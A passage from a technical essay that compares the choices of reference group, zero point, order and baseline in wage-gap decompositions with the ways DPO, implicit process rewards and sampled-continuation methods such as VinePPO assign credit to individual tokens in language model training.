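| Category 2 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Category 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Intercept | −0.20 | −0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The analyst needs only one regression to find the average. After computing the mean of the category coefficients, counting the omitted one as zero, the analyst subtracts that mean from each coefficient and adds it to the intercept. The result no longer depends on which category was omitted.

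The average still depends on how the analyst defines the categories. Suppose category 3 is "services", and the analyst splits it into two kinds of service job with identical pay. There are now four categories to omit, and omitting either service category gives an intercept part of 0.80. The average rises from 0.10 to 0.275, although nobody's pay has changed. Weighting each category by its share of the group's workers would prevent this, but would put the entire pay gap of 0.15 into the intercept. Yun rejects such weights because the categories would then contribute nothing to average pay in either group.

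Yun also concedes that averaging does not work for continuous variables. With three categories, an analyst can average the results from omitting each one in turn, but schooling can be measured from infinitely many starting points. For these variables, Yun advises analysts to follow the customs of their field. Averaging therefore cannot help an analyst choose between (−2, 12) and (6, 4).

Fortin and colleagues go further and argue that the search for a general solution is misguided. A normalized coefficient measures the distance from an average across categories. That average may not correspond to any actual worker, and it can change from one dataset to the next. If every study of education instead uses high-school graduates as the omitted group, readers can at least compare the results. Fortin and colleagues also quote a later paper in which Yun accepts that "some degree of arbitrariness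 in deriving a normalized equation is unavoidable."

Their alternative is to choose a counterfactual of interest. In the wage example, the intercept part is the pay gap between workers at the chosen zero point. It is −2 if zero means no schooling and 6 if zero means 8 years. Both are correct, but the second is probably more useful if nobody in the data has less than 8 years. An economist can also report the pay gap at each level of schooling, which is 6 at 8 years, 8 at 10 years and 10 at 12 years. These figures do not depend on which level of schooling is set as zero.

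The two sides also disagree about what kind of problem this is. Yun calls it an identification problem in the regression and says a suitable normalization resolves it. Fortin and colleagues use that term only when several values of a parameter fit the same model and population. They regard the choice of omitted group as a conceptual problem about what the analyst wants to know. The example of the split category supports their view, because the normalization gives one answer only after the analyst has decided what counts as a category.

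### The order in which factors change

Choosing a reference group can also be described as choosing the order in which factors change. If the economist gives A's workers B's schooling first and B's pay equation second, average pay goes from 20 to 22 to 32, and schooling gets 2. In the opposite order, pay goes from 20 to 28 to 32, and schooling gets 4. This dependence of each factor's contribution on the order is called path dependence.

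Changing each factor separately, and restoring it before changing the next, makes the order irrelevant, but the contributions no longer add up to the whole gap. Changing only schooling raises A's pay by 2 and changing only the pay equation raises it by 8, which leaves 2 of the gap of 12 unassigned.

Fortin and colleagues give a more consequential example. Between 1980 and 2000, union membership in the United States fell, and so did the share of jobs in manufacturing. If unions affect wage inequality most in manufacturing, the calculated effect of the decline in membership is larger with the 1980 mix of industries than with the 2000 mix.

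Order can matter even if the factors do not interact. Researchers often start with the raw gap between two groups and add characteristics to the regression one at a time, crediting each with the amount the gap shrinks. Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, shows that when the added characteristics are correlated, the credit each receives depends on the order in which they are added.

For example, suppose that B's workers score 2 points higher than A's on each of two tests, that every point on either test adds 1 to pay, and that B's workers get 1 more for unrecorded reasons, so the raw gap is 5. Suppose that within each group, workers who score a point higher on one test score half a point higher on the other, on average. When only the first test is in the regression, its coefficient is 1.5, because it includes part of the second test's effect. Adding the first test shrinks the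 unexplained gap by 3, and then adding the second shrinks it by only 1 more. In the opposite order, the second test accounts for 3 and the first for 1, although the two tests play identical roles.

Gelbach starts from the full regression instead. Each characteristic's contribution is its coefficient in that regression multiplied by the difference between the groups in that characteristic, so each test gets 1 × 2 = 2. This calculation includes the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition as a special case. The order of the characteristics doesn't affect the result because they are all in the equation from the start, though the analyst still decides which to include.

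### The Shapley value

In 1999 the economist Anthony Shorrocks proposed, as a more general remedy, calculating each factor's contribution under every possible ordering of the factors and averaging the results. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In a wage decomposition, the players are factors such as schooling and the pay equation.

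Let N be a set of n factors. For any subset S, let f(S) be the outcome when the factors in S have their new values and the others remain at a baseline. The contribution of factor j is

C(j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain j, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The second bracket is the change in the outcome when j joins the factors in S. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly those factors come before j.

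In the wage example, f is 20 with neither factor changed, 22 with only B's schooling, 28 with only B's pay equation and 32 with both. Schooling adds 2 when it comes first and 4 when it comes second, so it gets the average, 3. The pay equation adds 8 when it comes first and 10 when it comes second, so it gets 9. Each factor receives half of the interaction.

The Shapley value is the only rule with the following four properties, which Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, give in slightly different words:

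- The contributions add up to the outcome with every factor changed minus the outcome at the baseline.
- Two factors that make the same difference whenever they join the same other factors get equal contributions.
- A factor that never changes the outcome gets zero.
- If the outcome is a sum of two quantities, each factor's contribution is the sum of its contributions to the two. If the outcome doubles, so do the contributions.

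The second property, symmetry, is why the interaction is split evenly. A rule that always gave the whole interaction to schooling would have the other three properties. Symmetry is attractive when there is no reason to favor one factor, but it is a principle of fair division that wage data cannot confirm or refute.

Audoly and colleagues recommend the method for economic models in which many factors interact, and think economists use it too little. Quintero and colleagues are more skeptical about using it to choose between reference groups. If schooling explained 4 at one group's rates and −2 at the other's, the average would be 1, and a reader who saw only the average would not know that the two results had opposite signs. An analyst can answer this objection by reporting the result for each order along with the average.

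### Choices that remain after averaging

Averaging over orders removes the dependence on order, but the result still depends on other choices, such as how the economist defines the factors. Suppose the economist treats the intercept, pay per year of schooling, and schooling itself as separate factors. Counting schooling from zero gives Shapley values of −2 for the intercept, 11 for pay per year and 3 for schooling. Counting it from 8 years gives 6, 3 and 3. The contribution of pay per year falls from 11 to 3 only because the economist records schooling differently.

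The analyst must also decide what f measures. Suppose that in the example with two tests, employers reward only the first, and the second is correlated with it as before. If f is the amount by which the pay gap shrinks when a regression includes a given set of tests, the Shapley value gives 1.5 to the first test and 0.5 to the second, while Gelbach's calculation gives 2 and 0. The second test gets credit under the Shapley value because it predicts the first when the first is missing from the regression. This is consistent with the rule that irrelevant factors get zero, because including the second test changes the estimated gap in some regressions, even though the test has no effect on pay.

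Grouping factors can also change how much credit each one gets. Suppose workers get a bonus of 6 only if they have a degree, a license and ten years of experience. Each factor gets a credit of 2, but if the analyst combines the degree and the license into a single factor called "qualifications", experience gets 3. Audoly and colleagues recommend sensible grouping partly to save computation, since the number of combinations doubles with each added factor and exceeds a million with 20 factors.

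The baseline is also a choice. The earlier calculation started from A's workers with their actual 10 years of schooling and credited B's pay equation with 9. If we start instead from A's workers with no schooling, who would earn 10, the total to divide is 22. Schooling then gets 18 and the pay equation gets 4. Audoly and colleagues note that the method always needs some value to represent the absence of a factor. Zero is natural for some quantities, but the absence of a wage or a price has no obvious meaning in an economic model.

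### From wages to tokens

The table matches each dispute about wages with a choice about token credit. None of the cited sources makes this comparison.

| Dispute about wages | What the economist chooses | Matching choice for token credit |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | Whose pay rates to use in valuing extra schooling | The continuation policy, which is the model assumed to finish the response |
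| Omitted group or zero point | Where schooling starts, or which category has a coefficient of zero | The potential, or a normalization that fixes it |
| Interaction | Who gets the 2 that exists only when schooling and pay rates both differ | Who gets the 1 that BD scores only because it contains both B and D |
| Order | Which factor changes first | Left to right, another order, or an average over orders, as in Shapley methods for language models |
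| Baseline | What the absence of a factor means | The baseline response, which is the text, blank or mask that replaces a removed token |
| Grouping | Whether a degree and a license count as one factor | Whether to credit tokens, sentences or reasoning steps |

The two problems are most alike in the choice of zero point, which in both cases moves an amount between terms without changing the total. A pay equation has one such free number for each continuous characteristic, and a token tree has one for each unfinished prefix. Direct preference optimization has its own zero point. Under Rafailov and colleagues' definition of its token rewards, a token gets zero when the trained model and the reference policy give it the same probability.

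The reference group corresponds to the continuation policy because both set the conditions under which a difference is valued. In the small tree, B's advantage rises from 1/4 to 1/2 if the policy always picks D after B but still picks A and B equally often. The two advantages come from different policies, just as 2 and 4 come from different pay rates.

The analogy between wages and text is weaker for order. Economists average over both orders because a worker's schooling and the pay equation have no natural sequence. Text has one, since the model picks D when B is already in place, so a developer can reasonably credit tokens from left to right. But choosing an order leaves more to decide for text than for wages. Once the economist decides to change schooling first, the fitted equations give the halfway figure of 22. The checker gives no such figure for the unfinished response B, so the developer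 still has to decide what B alone is worth.

A developer can also estimate a prefix's value by experiment, returning a model to the prefix B and generating 1,000 continuations. If half succeed, the estimated value of B under the model's current policy is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.016. Economists cannot restart a worker's career with the worker in the other group, so the figure of 22 is an inference. It relies on the assumption that workers with the same recorded schooling do not differ between the groups in unrecorded ways that affect pay.

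Reruns are harder when the model acts as an agent. Zhang describes difference rewards, an older method that compares the actual result with the result when a default replaces one action. The comparison requires either running the environment again or predicting the result. If the environment includes a website, the site may have changed since the first attempt. Even for plain text, a developer must choose the default action or the continuation policy before the rerun.

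## Which credit does direct preference optimization select?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons of whole responses, yet the trained model implies a credit for every token. That credit is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for the token and the reference policy's. A developer can calculate it from the two models with little computation, and several methods use it as a per-token reward. The comparisons alone would allow any credit for the token B, so the single value DPO selects comes from the reference policy and β.

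### From comparisons to a probability ratio

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF, in which β sets the cost of leaving the reference policy. For a given prompt, the policy π* that maximizes this objective gives each response y the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(s(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference policy, s(y) is the score, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy picks each token in the small tree with probability 1/2, and β is 1. Each response starts at 25 percent. Under π*, BD rises to 47.5 percent and the others fall to 17.5 percent each.

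Solving the formula for the score gives

s(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO therefore replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula with the log-ratio and trains the model so that the predicted preferences match the recorded ones.

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio of a response is a sum with one term for each token:

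c(h, a) = β log[π(a | h) / π_ref(a | h)]

This shows that the terms sum to the score, apart from a constant that depends on the prompt. Any other division of the score would have the same sum, so this gives no reason to treat a single term as the credit for a token. Rafailov and colleagues give a reason with a second derivation, which works token by token.

### The same ratio, token by token

The second derivation begins with an arbitrary reward r(h, a) for each token and keeps the penalty for leaving the reference policy. The soft prefix value V(h) is the most that any policy can achieve from the prefix h onward, counting expected future reward minus the penalty. It is zero for a complete response. For an unfinished prefix it is

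V(h) = β log Σ π_ref(a | h) × exp([r(h, a) + V(ha)] / β)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens a. The best policy picks each token with probability

π*(a | h) = π_ref(a | h) × exp([r(h, a) + V(ha) − V(h)] / β)

Taking logarithms gives the central result:

β log[π*(a | h) / π_ref(a | h)] = r(h, a) + V(ha) − V(h)

The right-hand side is the formula for potential shaping, with the soft prefix value as the potential, so DPO's credit is a shaped version of whatever reward the derivation starts from.

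With terminal credit as the starting reward, the soft prefix value simplifies to β times the logarithm of the average of exp(score/β) over the reference policy's continuations. The exponential gives good continuations more weight than they would have in an ordinary average. After B, half the continuations score 1 and half score 0, so the ordinary prefix value is 0.5 and the soft one is log[(e + 1)/2], or 0.620. At the prompt, the ordinary value is 0.25 and the soft one is 0.357.

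B therefore gets a credit of 0.620 − 0.357 = 0.263, and D after B gets 1 − 0.620 = 0.380. The two credits sum to 0.643, which is BD's score of 1 minus the prompt constant of 0.357.

| Token | DPO credit | Reference probability | Trained probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.357 | 50% | 35% |
| B | 0.263 | 50% | 65% |
| C after A | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| D after A | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| C after B | −0.620 | 50% | 27% |
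| D after B | 0.380 | 50% | 73% |

These credits have some attractive properties. In the failed response BC, B keeps its positive credit and C gets all the blame. In AC and AD, A gets all the blame, and the second token gets zero because the response could no longer succeed after A.

### What the theorems guarantee

Rewards that differ only by potential shaping produce the same preferences. According to Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues, every class of rewards equivalent in this way contains a log-ratio of the DPO form, for any given reference policy and positive β. DPO can therefore fit any preferences that a per-token reward could generate under the Bradley–Terry formula.

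DPO doesn't necessarily recover the reward behind people's choices, though a reader could take that from the paper's looser statement that DPO can "flexibly model any possible dense reward function." If a person judged responses by the early credit described before, with 1 for B and −1 for C after B, they would make the same choices as a person who cared only about the last token. DPO would give B a credit of 0.263 in both cases.

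A second result, Lemma 1, is easy to misread in the same way. A Q-function gives the value of picking a token after a prefix, which here is the token's reward plus the soft value of the longer prefix. Rafailov and colleagues also add a term for the token's reference probability, which doesn't affect the argument below. The lemma states that in a token tree, rewards and optimal Q-functions match one to one. The proof takes two different rewards and works backward from the ends of responses to the first step where they differ. All later rewards agree, so the later values agree too, and the Q-functions must differ at that step. The proof relies on text never returning to an earlier prefix.

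So we could compute the reward if we knew the Q-function, but we can't learn the Q-function from preferences. Under terminal credit, the Q-values after B are 1 for D and 0 for C. Under early credit, they are 0 for D and −1 for C. The best policy depends only on the difference, which is 1 in both cases, so it picks D 73 percent of the time under either credit. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge this. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Adding the same amount to all the logits changes the Q-function and the reward but not the text the model produces. This amount can be chosen separately for each unfinished prefix, as the potential could.

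### The condition that picks one credit

After every prefix, the trained model's probabilities add up to 1. Writing those probabilities in terms of the credits gives

Σ π_ref(a | h) × exp(c(h, a)/β) = 1

DPO imposes this normalization, which means that the reference-weighted average of exp(credit/β) is 1 at every unfinished prefix. After B, the exponentials are 1.462 for D and 0.538 for C, and their average is 1. Terminal credit does not meet this condition because its average after B is 1.86. Early credit does not meet it either, with an average of 0.68.

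Only one credit in each class satisfies the condition. We can find it by starting with any credit that fits the judgments and solving for a potential that is zero at complete responses. The condition first determines the potential at prefixes where every possible next token ends the response. From those values, it determines the potential one token earlier, and so on back to the prompt. In the small tree, the three conditions at the prompt, A and B determine the three numbers that preferences leave free.

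### Changing the reference policy or β

The condition contains π_ref and β, so changing either one changes the credits, even though the scores stay the same. Suppose the reference policy still picks A and B equally often but now picks D after B 90 percent of the time. The soft value of B rises to 0.935 and that of the prompt to 0.573. B now gets a credit of 0.362, more than five times D's 0.065, whereas D got more credit than B with the even reference.

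| β | Even reference: B | Even reference: D | Reference picks D 90% of the time: B | Reference picks D 90% of the time: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.263 | 0.380 | 0.362 | 0.065 |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.011 |
| Near zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As β grows, the soft value approaches the ordinary average over the reference policy's continuations. The credits then approach ordinary advantages, which for the even reference are the 1/4 and 1/2 worked out at the start. As β goes to zero, the penalty for departing from the reference vanishes, and the best policy always produces BD. The soft value is then 1 both at the prompt and after B, so the right tokens get zero credit, while A gets −1 and C after B gets −1.

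The reference policy also limits how much positive credit a token can get. No probability can exceed 1, so a token's credit cannot exceed β log(1/π_ref). If the reference policy gives a token a probability of 0.99 and β is 1, the token's credit is at most about 0.01, however important the token is. Negative credit has no such limit. DPO therefore gives almost no positive credit to a predictable but essential step in a proof, while it can give a large negative credit to an unusual mistake.

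DPO measures credit relative to the reference policy, so a token with zero credit isn't necessarily neutral in quality. This helps explain why the probability of preferred responses often falls during DPO training. Unless training has changed nothing, the normalization makes the average credit of text drawn from the reference policy negative. In the first example, the average at the prompt is (0.263 − 0.357)/2, or −0.047. Developers often make the reference policy by fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses, so those responses resemble the reference policy's own text. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the preferred responses should then have negative credit on average too. In their summarization experiments, the credit of both preferred and rejected responses fell after such fine-tuning, while the gap between them grew. Without the fine-tuning, the credit of preferred responses stayed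 above zero.

DPO's credit still has a definite meaning. Rewards that differ only by shaping have the same best policy, so they lead to the same log-ratio. The credit for a token measures how much that token changes the best result still obtainable, after subtracting the penalty for departing from the reference. Similarly, the explained part of a wage gap has a definite value once the economist has decided whose pay rates to use.

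### Do the credits find mistakes?

The best-known evidence that DPO's per-token credits can identify errors comes from a summary of a Reddit post. The poster had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000, was offered $38,000 for an entry-level job, and wondered whether to negotiate. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary and changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position. They then computed each token's credit with a DPO-trained version of Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. The false salary and job title stood out, while the other tokens kept roughly the same credit as in the correct summary. Two other edited summaries, one with an invented "busted knee" and one with an "iPhone", gave similar results.

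The theory predicts this pattern for mistakes that later text cannot repair. Once a summary contains a false salary, nearly every continuation is worse, so the soft value falls at the false number rather than at the end marker. But the evidence is a few colored examples with no measured error rate, and Rafailov and colleagues call for a larger study.

Log-ratios that don't come from DPO training can also single out altered tokens. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compared the token probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B with and without a description of a user's views in the prompt. The largest differences appeared at the words on which two versions of a statement disagreed. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) used a model that had only learned to imitate example answers. When they changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a calculation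 of overtime pay, the wrong digit got a low credit. These results suggest that language models often respond to a local change locally, whether or not they were trained on preferences.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested their theory with beam search, which keeps several partial texts at each step and extends the most probable ones. They show that searching for high reward, guided by the soft prefix value, amounts to searching for probable text under the DPO model. On 256 held-out Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, using five beams raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, which they attribute to over-optimizing a learned reward.

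The gain from beam search shows that the model's probabilities carry useful information about unfinished text, but it can't be evidence for one division of the score over another. Beam search uses only the policy's probabilities, and all the rewards in a class have the same best policy, so the search results would be the same under terminal credit, early credit or DPO's credit.

### Too few comparisons to settle the credits

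The calculations so far assume that DPO learns the score of every response. Real data cover only a tiny fraction of responses, which creates a second ambiguity that the normalization does not remove.

Suppose the data contain only comparisons between BD and AC, and 73 percent of people prefer BD. The totals of the two responses must then differ by 1. One model can achieve this by picking B 73 percent of the time and leaving the second token at even odds, which gives B a credit of 0.380 and D a credit of 0. Another can leave the first token at even odds, then pick D 73 percent of the time after B and C 27 percent of the time after A, which gives B a credit of 0 and D a credit of 0.380. Both models satisfy the normalization with the same reference and β and fit the data perfectly.

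Comparisons involving BC would distinguish these two models. For responses of hundreds of tokens, though, nobody could collect enough comparisons to cover all the continuations that each soft value depends on. Much of the credit therefore depends on how the network generalizes from the responses it was trained on. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for log-ratio rewards in general. They call these rewards only "weakly identified" at the token level and warn that the credits may reflect formatting or other features that happen to accompany success.

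In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness in the totals by comparing log-ratio rewards with ordinary reward models. Even with the same data, loss function and underlying language model, the log-ratio rewards relied more on superficial features of the wording and often generalized worse.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, looked directly at the credit DPO gives each token. In their example, a user asks for five numbers to be put in descending order and wants to know which comes first. DPO gave nearly the same credit to most tokens. It gave lower credit to a few errors in the rejected answer, including a misplaced "13", but did not pick out subtler differences. Their alternative, DPO-BMC, has a stronger model rewrite the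 rejected response with as few changes as possible, then gives extra weight to the tokens that changed. In the same example, DPO-BMC gave higher credit to phrases such as "descending order" and penalized the errors more clearly.

This is one example against the three edited summaries, so the two papers hardly settle the matter. Jiang and colleagues also report that DPO-BMC ranked 73.6 percent of held-out pairs correctly, against 72.2 percent for DPO, and widened the average gap between preferred and rejected responses from 0.54 to 0.74. Those figures measure totals, so they don't show whether the credit went to the right tokens. On question answering, average accuracy rose from 61.3 to 65.1 percent. The rewritten data alone raised it to 63.4 percent and the extra weights alone to 62.5, so the rewritten data probably helped more than the weights.

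Terms added without weights can still contribute unequally to the total, as when rent makes up most of a household budget. Jiang and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they also argue that DPO assumes equal contributions because it adds up the token terms without weights.

### Training on right and wrong answers

The log-ratio can also be trained on a checker's verdicts. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) train a model so that the total log-ratio of a response, passed through a logistic function, predicts whether the answer is correct. They then use each step's log-ratio as its reward. These implicit process rewards need no step labels. Labeling steps by sampling continuations, the method they compare against, took 38.8 times as much computation as training an ordinary outcome model.

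Their Proposition 3.1 states that the running total of the log-ratios up to a given token equals

β log(average of exp(total/β) over the reference policy's continuations)

where "total" is the log-ratio of a complete response. This is the soft prefix value again, measured from a value of zero at the prompt. Proposition 3.2 gives the limits. For a fixed set of totals, the expression approaches the average total as β grows and the highest total as β goes to zero.

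Yuan and colleagues argue that a value between the average and the maximum could be more accurate than either. The average may be too low because a weak model often fails to finish a promising solution, and the maximum may be too high because one lucky continuation is enough to raise it. That is plausible, but β determines where the intermediate value lies, and it can still be further from the truth than one of them.

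The first proposition follows from the normalization alone, so it holds for any two language models, including an untrained one. It ensures that the scores of unfinished text are consistent with the model's own scores for complete responses. It does not ensure that those scores match the checker's verdicts on responses the model has never seen, although the credit for a step depends on those responses too.

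Training on verdicts also doesn't allow an arbitrary constant to be added to the total of every response to a prompt, as training on comparisons does. If a question is so easy that nearly every response is correct, an accurate predictor should give nearly every response a positive total. The normalization rules this out, because the totals of responses sampled from the reference policy must average zero or less. DPO avoids this conflict because it uses only the differences between responses' totals.

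The method worked well at choosing among solutions. Yuan and colleagues trained on eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems, with a β of 0.05. To select the best of many new solutions, they scored each by its weakest step. The implicit rewards outperformed the team's own versions of two methods that train on labeled steps. Adding step labels brought no further gain, though those labels came from the outcomes of sampled continuations.

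Another result from the same paper suggests that this test is not very sensitive to the credits. When the starting model had already learned from preferences, removing the reference policy from the reward calculation caused little or no loss of accuracy. Removing the reference changes every token's credit and makes all the credits zero or negative. If such different credits select equally good solutions, success at selection is weak evidence that the original credits were right.

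Gao and colleagues ran a more direct test with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in step-by-step solutions. DPO's credits reached an F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy, of 27.8 out of 100, and implicit process rewards reached 25.4. A model with the same log-ratio form, but trained to predict the outcome from every prefix, reached 39.1. The three were much closer at choosing the best of several complete solutions, with accuracies of 25.1, 26.3 and 28.1 percent. One would expect this if training had determined the total credit for a solution better than its division among the steps. Part of the gap on ProcessBench may arise because its solutions have a different format from the training data.

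Weak credits may still help a model learn. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRIME, which trains the log-ratio model alongside the policy, using the checker's verdicts on the policy's latest responses. Wang and colleagues explain that the policy update uses both the log-ratio model's token rewards and the ordinary outcome reward. PRIME improved on a supervised model by 15.1% on average across reasoning benchmarks, and the resulting model beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven of them with a tenth of its training data. Since the policy also received the outcome reward, the comparison with a supervised model does not show how much the token credits contributed.

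In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the policy's divergence from the reference as a signal for each token but take the signal's direction from the outcome. If the policy has become more certain of a token than the reference was, the token gets a reward in a correct response and a penalty in an incorrect one. DPO gives B a credit of 0.263 in both BD and BC, whereas this rule would make B's credit negative in BC. However, Yu and colleagues found that 51.5 percent of the steps in a model's wrong answers were correct, so the rule can penalize many good steps.

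### Defending the log-ratio as a convention

Standard DPO defines the credits using the reference policy in its training objective, while other methods choose the reference policy afterward. *Beyond Imitation* shows that the log-probabilities of a model trained on example answers are a shaped version of some reward, which is unique only up to shaping. Used directly as rewards, they favor short responses because a log-probability is never positive. The method therefore subtracts the log-probabilities of a checkpoint from halfway through training. This changes the total credit for responses as well as its distribution across tokens, so a different checkpoint could make a different response the best one.

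Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, face a similar choice when they train one model hard on a fixed batch of responses and use its log-ratios to teach another. Dividing by the probabilities of the policy that generated the batch makes the student more likely to surpass its teacher, while dividing by the student's current probabilities keeps the student closer to where it started. They choose based on results, without asking which gives the true credit.

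Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, multiply each token's log-ratio by a weight, which a small network computes from the size of the log-ratio and the reference policy's uncertainty at that point. They concede that shaping makes token rewards non-unique, but argue that the log-ratio is a "canonical" way to divide the credit, which anyone can reproduce from the same trained model and reference, and that it works in practice.

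Reproducibility is an advantage, much the same one Yun claimed for averaging over omitted categories. But it holds only for a fixed pair of models, and the trained model changes at every update. Zhao and colleagues found only a 56 percent overlap between the tokens with the largest log-ratios early in DPO training and those with the largest late in training. They conclude that the weights should keep changing as the model learns.

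Zhao and colleagues' argument for the weights also assumes more than the convention provides. It treats each log-ratio as a noisy measurement of a "true token reward" and derives the weights that minimize the noise. If shaping leaves token rewards undetermined, the comparisons do not determine that true reward. The weights also change the totals, and the normalizing terms that cancel in ordinary DPO no longer cancel. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and call their objective an approximation.

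Se-DPO beat DPO on two of three benchmarks. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and one set of preference labels, its win rate was 50.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2, against 40.8 for DPO, and 43.3 on Arena-Hard, against 36.2. With weights computed once early in training and then frozen, the win rates were only 41.2 and 38.3, so most of the gain depended on updating the weights. On MT-Bench, which rates answers from 1 to 10, Se-DPO scored lower than DPO, 6.9 against 8.2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that gains in head-to-head comparisons may not carry over to absolute ratings, and leave the trade-off for later work.

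## What do rewards based on prefix value assume about the rest of the response?

A developer can estimate how promising an unfinished response is by having a model finish it many times and counting the successes. A step that raises the success rate from 25 to 75 percent gets a credit of 0.5. This credit depends on the continuation policy, the model that writes the endings, just as DPO's credit depends on the reference policy.

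### Crediting a step by sampling continuations

The developer cuts a finished response into steps, at line breaks or after a fixed number of tokens. At each cut, a model writes several new continuations of the text so far, and the checker scores them. The fraction that succeed is an estimate of the prefix value. Each step's reward is the estimate at its end minus the estimate at its start. For the last step, the response's actual score replaces the estimate at the end.

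Suppose a model solves a problem in three steps, and the developer samples four continuations from the prompt and four after each of the first two steps. One succeeds from the prompt, one after the first step and three after the second. The original solution was correct, so its score is 1. Each step's credit is the change in estimated value, which gives credits of 0, 0.5 and 0.25. They add up to 0.75, the score of 1 minus the estimate of 0.25 at the prompt. This is potential-based shaping, with the estimated prefix value as the potential. An error in a middle estimate therefore moves credit between two neighboring steps without changing the total. Such errors can be large, because four continuations from a prefix with a true value of 0.5 give an estimate with a standard error of 0.25.

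*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses this procedure inside PPO. It relies on a language model's ability to resume from any prefix, whereas most simulated environments can restart only from the beginning. The current model writes the continuations, which are used to estimate values but not as training examples. Every token in a reasoning step gets the step's credit as its gradient weight.

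In one example, a single step supplies the key insight, and the model always finishes correctly from there. The later steps get no credit, although the solution would be incomplete without them. This seems common, because most steps hardly changed the model's chance of success on a sample of competition mathematics problems.

### One response, many continuation policies

In the small tree, if the policy picks each continuation equally often, B gets 0.25 and D gets 0.5 in the successful response BD. These are the advantages worked out earlier. If the policy instead picks D after B 90 percent of the time, B gets 0.45 and D gets 0.1, although the response and its score are the same.

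| Continuation policy | Value at prompt | Value after B | Credit for B | Credit for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks every token evenly | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Picks A or B evenly, then D after B 90% of the time | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Picks A or B evenly, then always D after B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always picks B, then D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks C after B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
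| Always picks A, but would pick D after B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows reproduce terminal credit and early credit, which look like conflicting ways to assign credit for the same response. Terminal credit would result if the continuations came from a solver that can't complete a partial response correctly, because only the finished answer would change its chance of success.

More generally, suppose the continuation policy opens with B with probability p and picks D after B with probability v. The value is v after B and pv at the prompt, so B gets v(1 − p) and D gets 1 − v. By choosing p and v, we can give B and D any two nonnegative credits that add up to at most 1. Basing credit on prefix values rules out the earlier table's arbitrary credit of −2 for B, but the credits for B and D still depend on which continuation policy we choose.

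### Whose continuations are the right ones?

A step's credit measures whether the step made success more likely for the model that generates the continuations. If that model is stronger than the current one, it may not have needed the step.

An ideal solver's continuations show only whether success is still possible. If there is room left in the response, an ideal solver can correct almost any mistake, so a false statement in the middle of a proof might not lower the reward. A teacher who wants to find the first invalid step needs to check the logic of each step, which prefix values don't measure.

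The step that gets encouraged can also depend on whether the current model or a stronger one finishes the response. Suppose the current model opens half its solutions with algebra and half with trial and error. It succeeds 10 percent of the time after algebra and 60 percent after trial and error, while a stronger model continuing from the same openings succeeds 100 and 90 percent of the time. If each opening's credit is its success rate minus the average for the two, the stronger model's continuations give algebra 0.05 and trial and error −0.05. The current model's continuations give algebra −0.25 and trial and error 0.25. If the current model switched entirely to algebra, its success rate would fall from 35 to 10 percent, although the switch might help later if the model learned to do algebra well.

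The best argument for using the current model to generate continuations comes from the policy gradient. An algorithm can weight a token by the final score of the response. The prefix value after the token is the average of that score over the current model's continuations, so the algorithm can replace the score with this value and subtract the value before the token without changing the average update. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that this holds even with a single continuation per cut, since the estimate is right on average. It doesn't hold for another model's continuations, so the current model is the correct continuation policy for making a small improvement to that model.

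These credits give the same average update as the outcome score, so any benefit must come from less noise or from how the algorithm processes a finite batch.

The credits also change as the model learns. If training moved the model from the first policy in the table to the second, B would get more credit than D instead of less. Once the model always produces BD, both get zero. An algorithm that recomputes the credits at every update can use them correctly throughout training, but saved credits reflect the model's policy when they were computed, so they aren't a lasting measure of how much B contributed.

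### Learned critics

Sampling continuations takes a lot of compute. PPO instead uses a second network, called a critic, to predict the final score. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the prediction would approach the average score of the continuations. In practice, the training data usually contain only one continuation of a long prefix, so the prediction depends on how the network generalizes from similar text. Because the critic is trained on earlier responses, its predictions also partly reflect earlier versions of the model.

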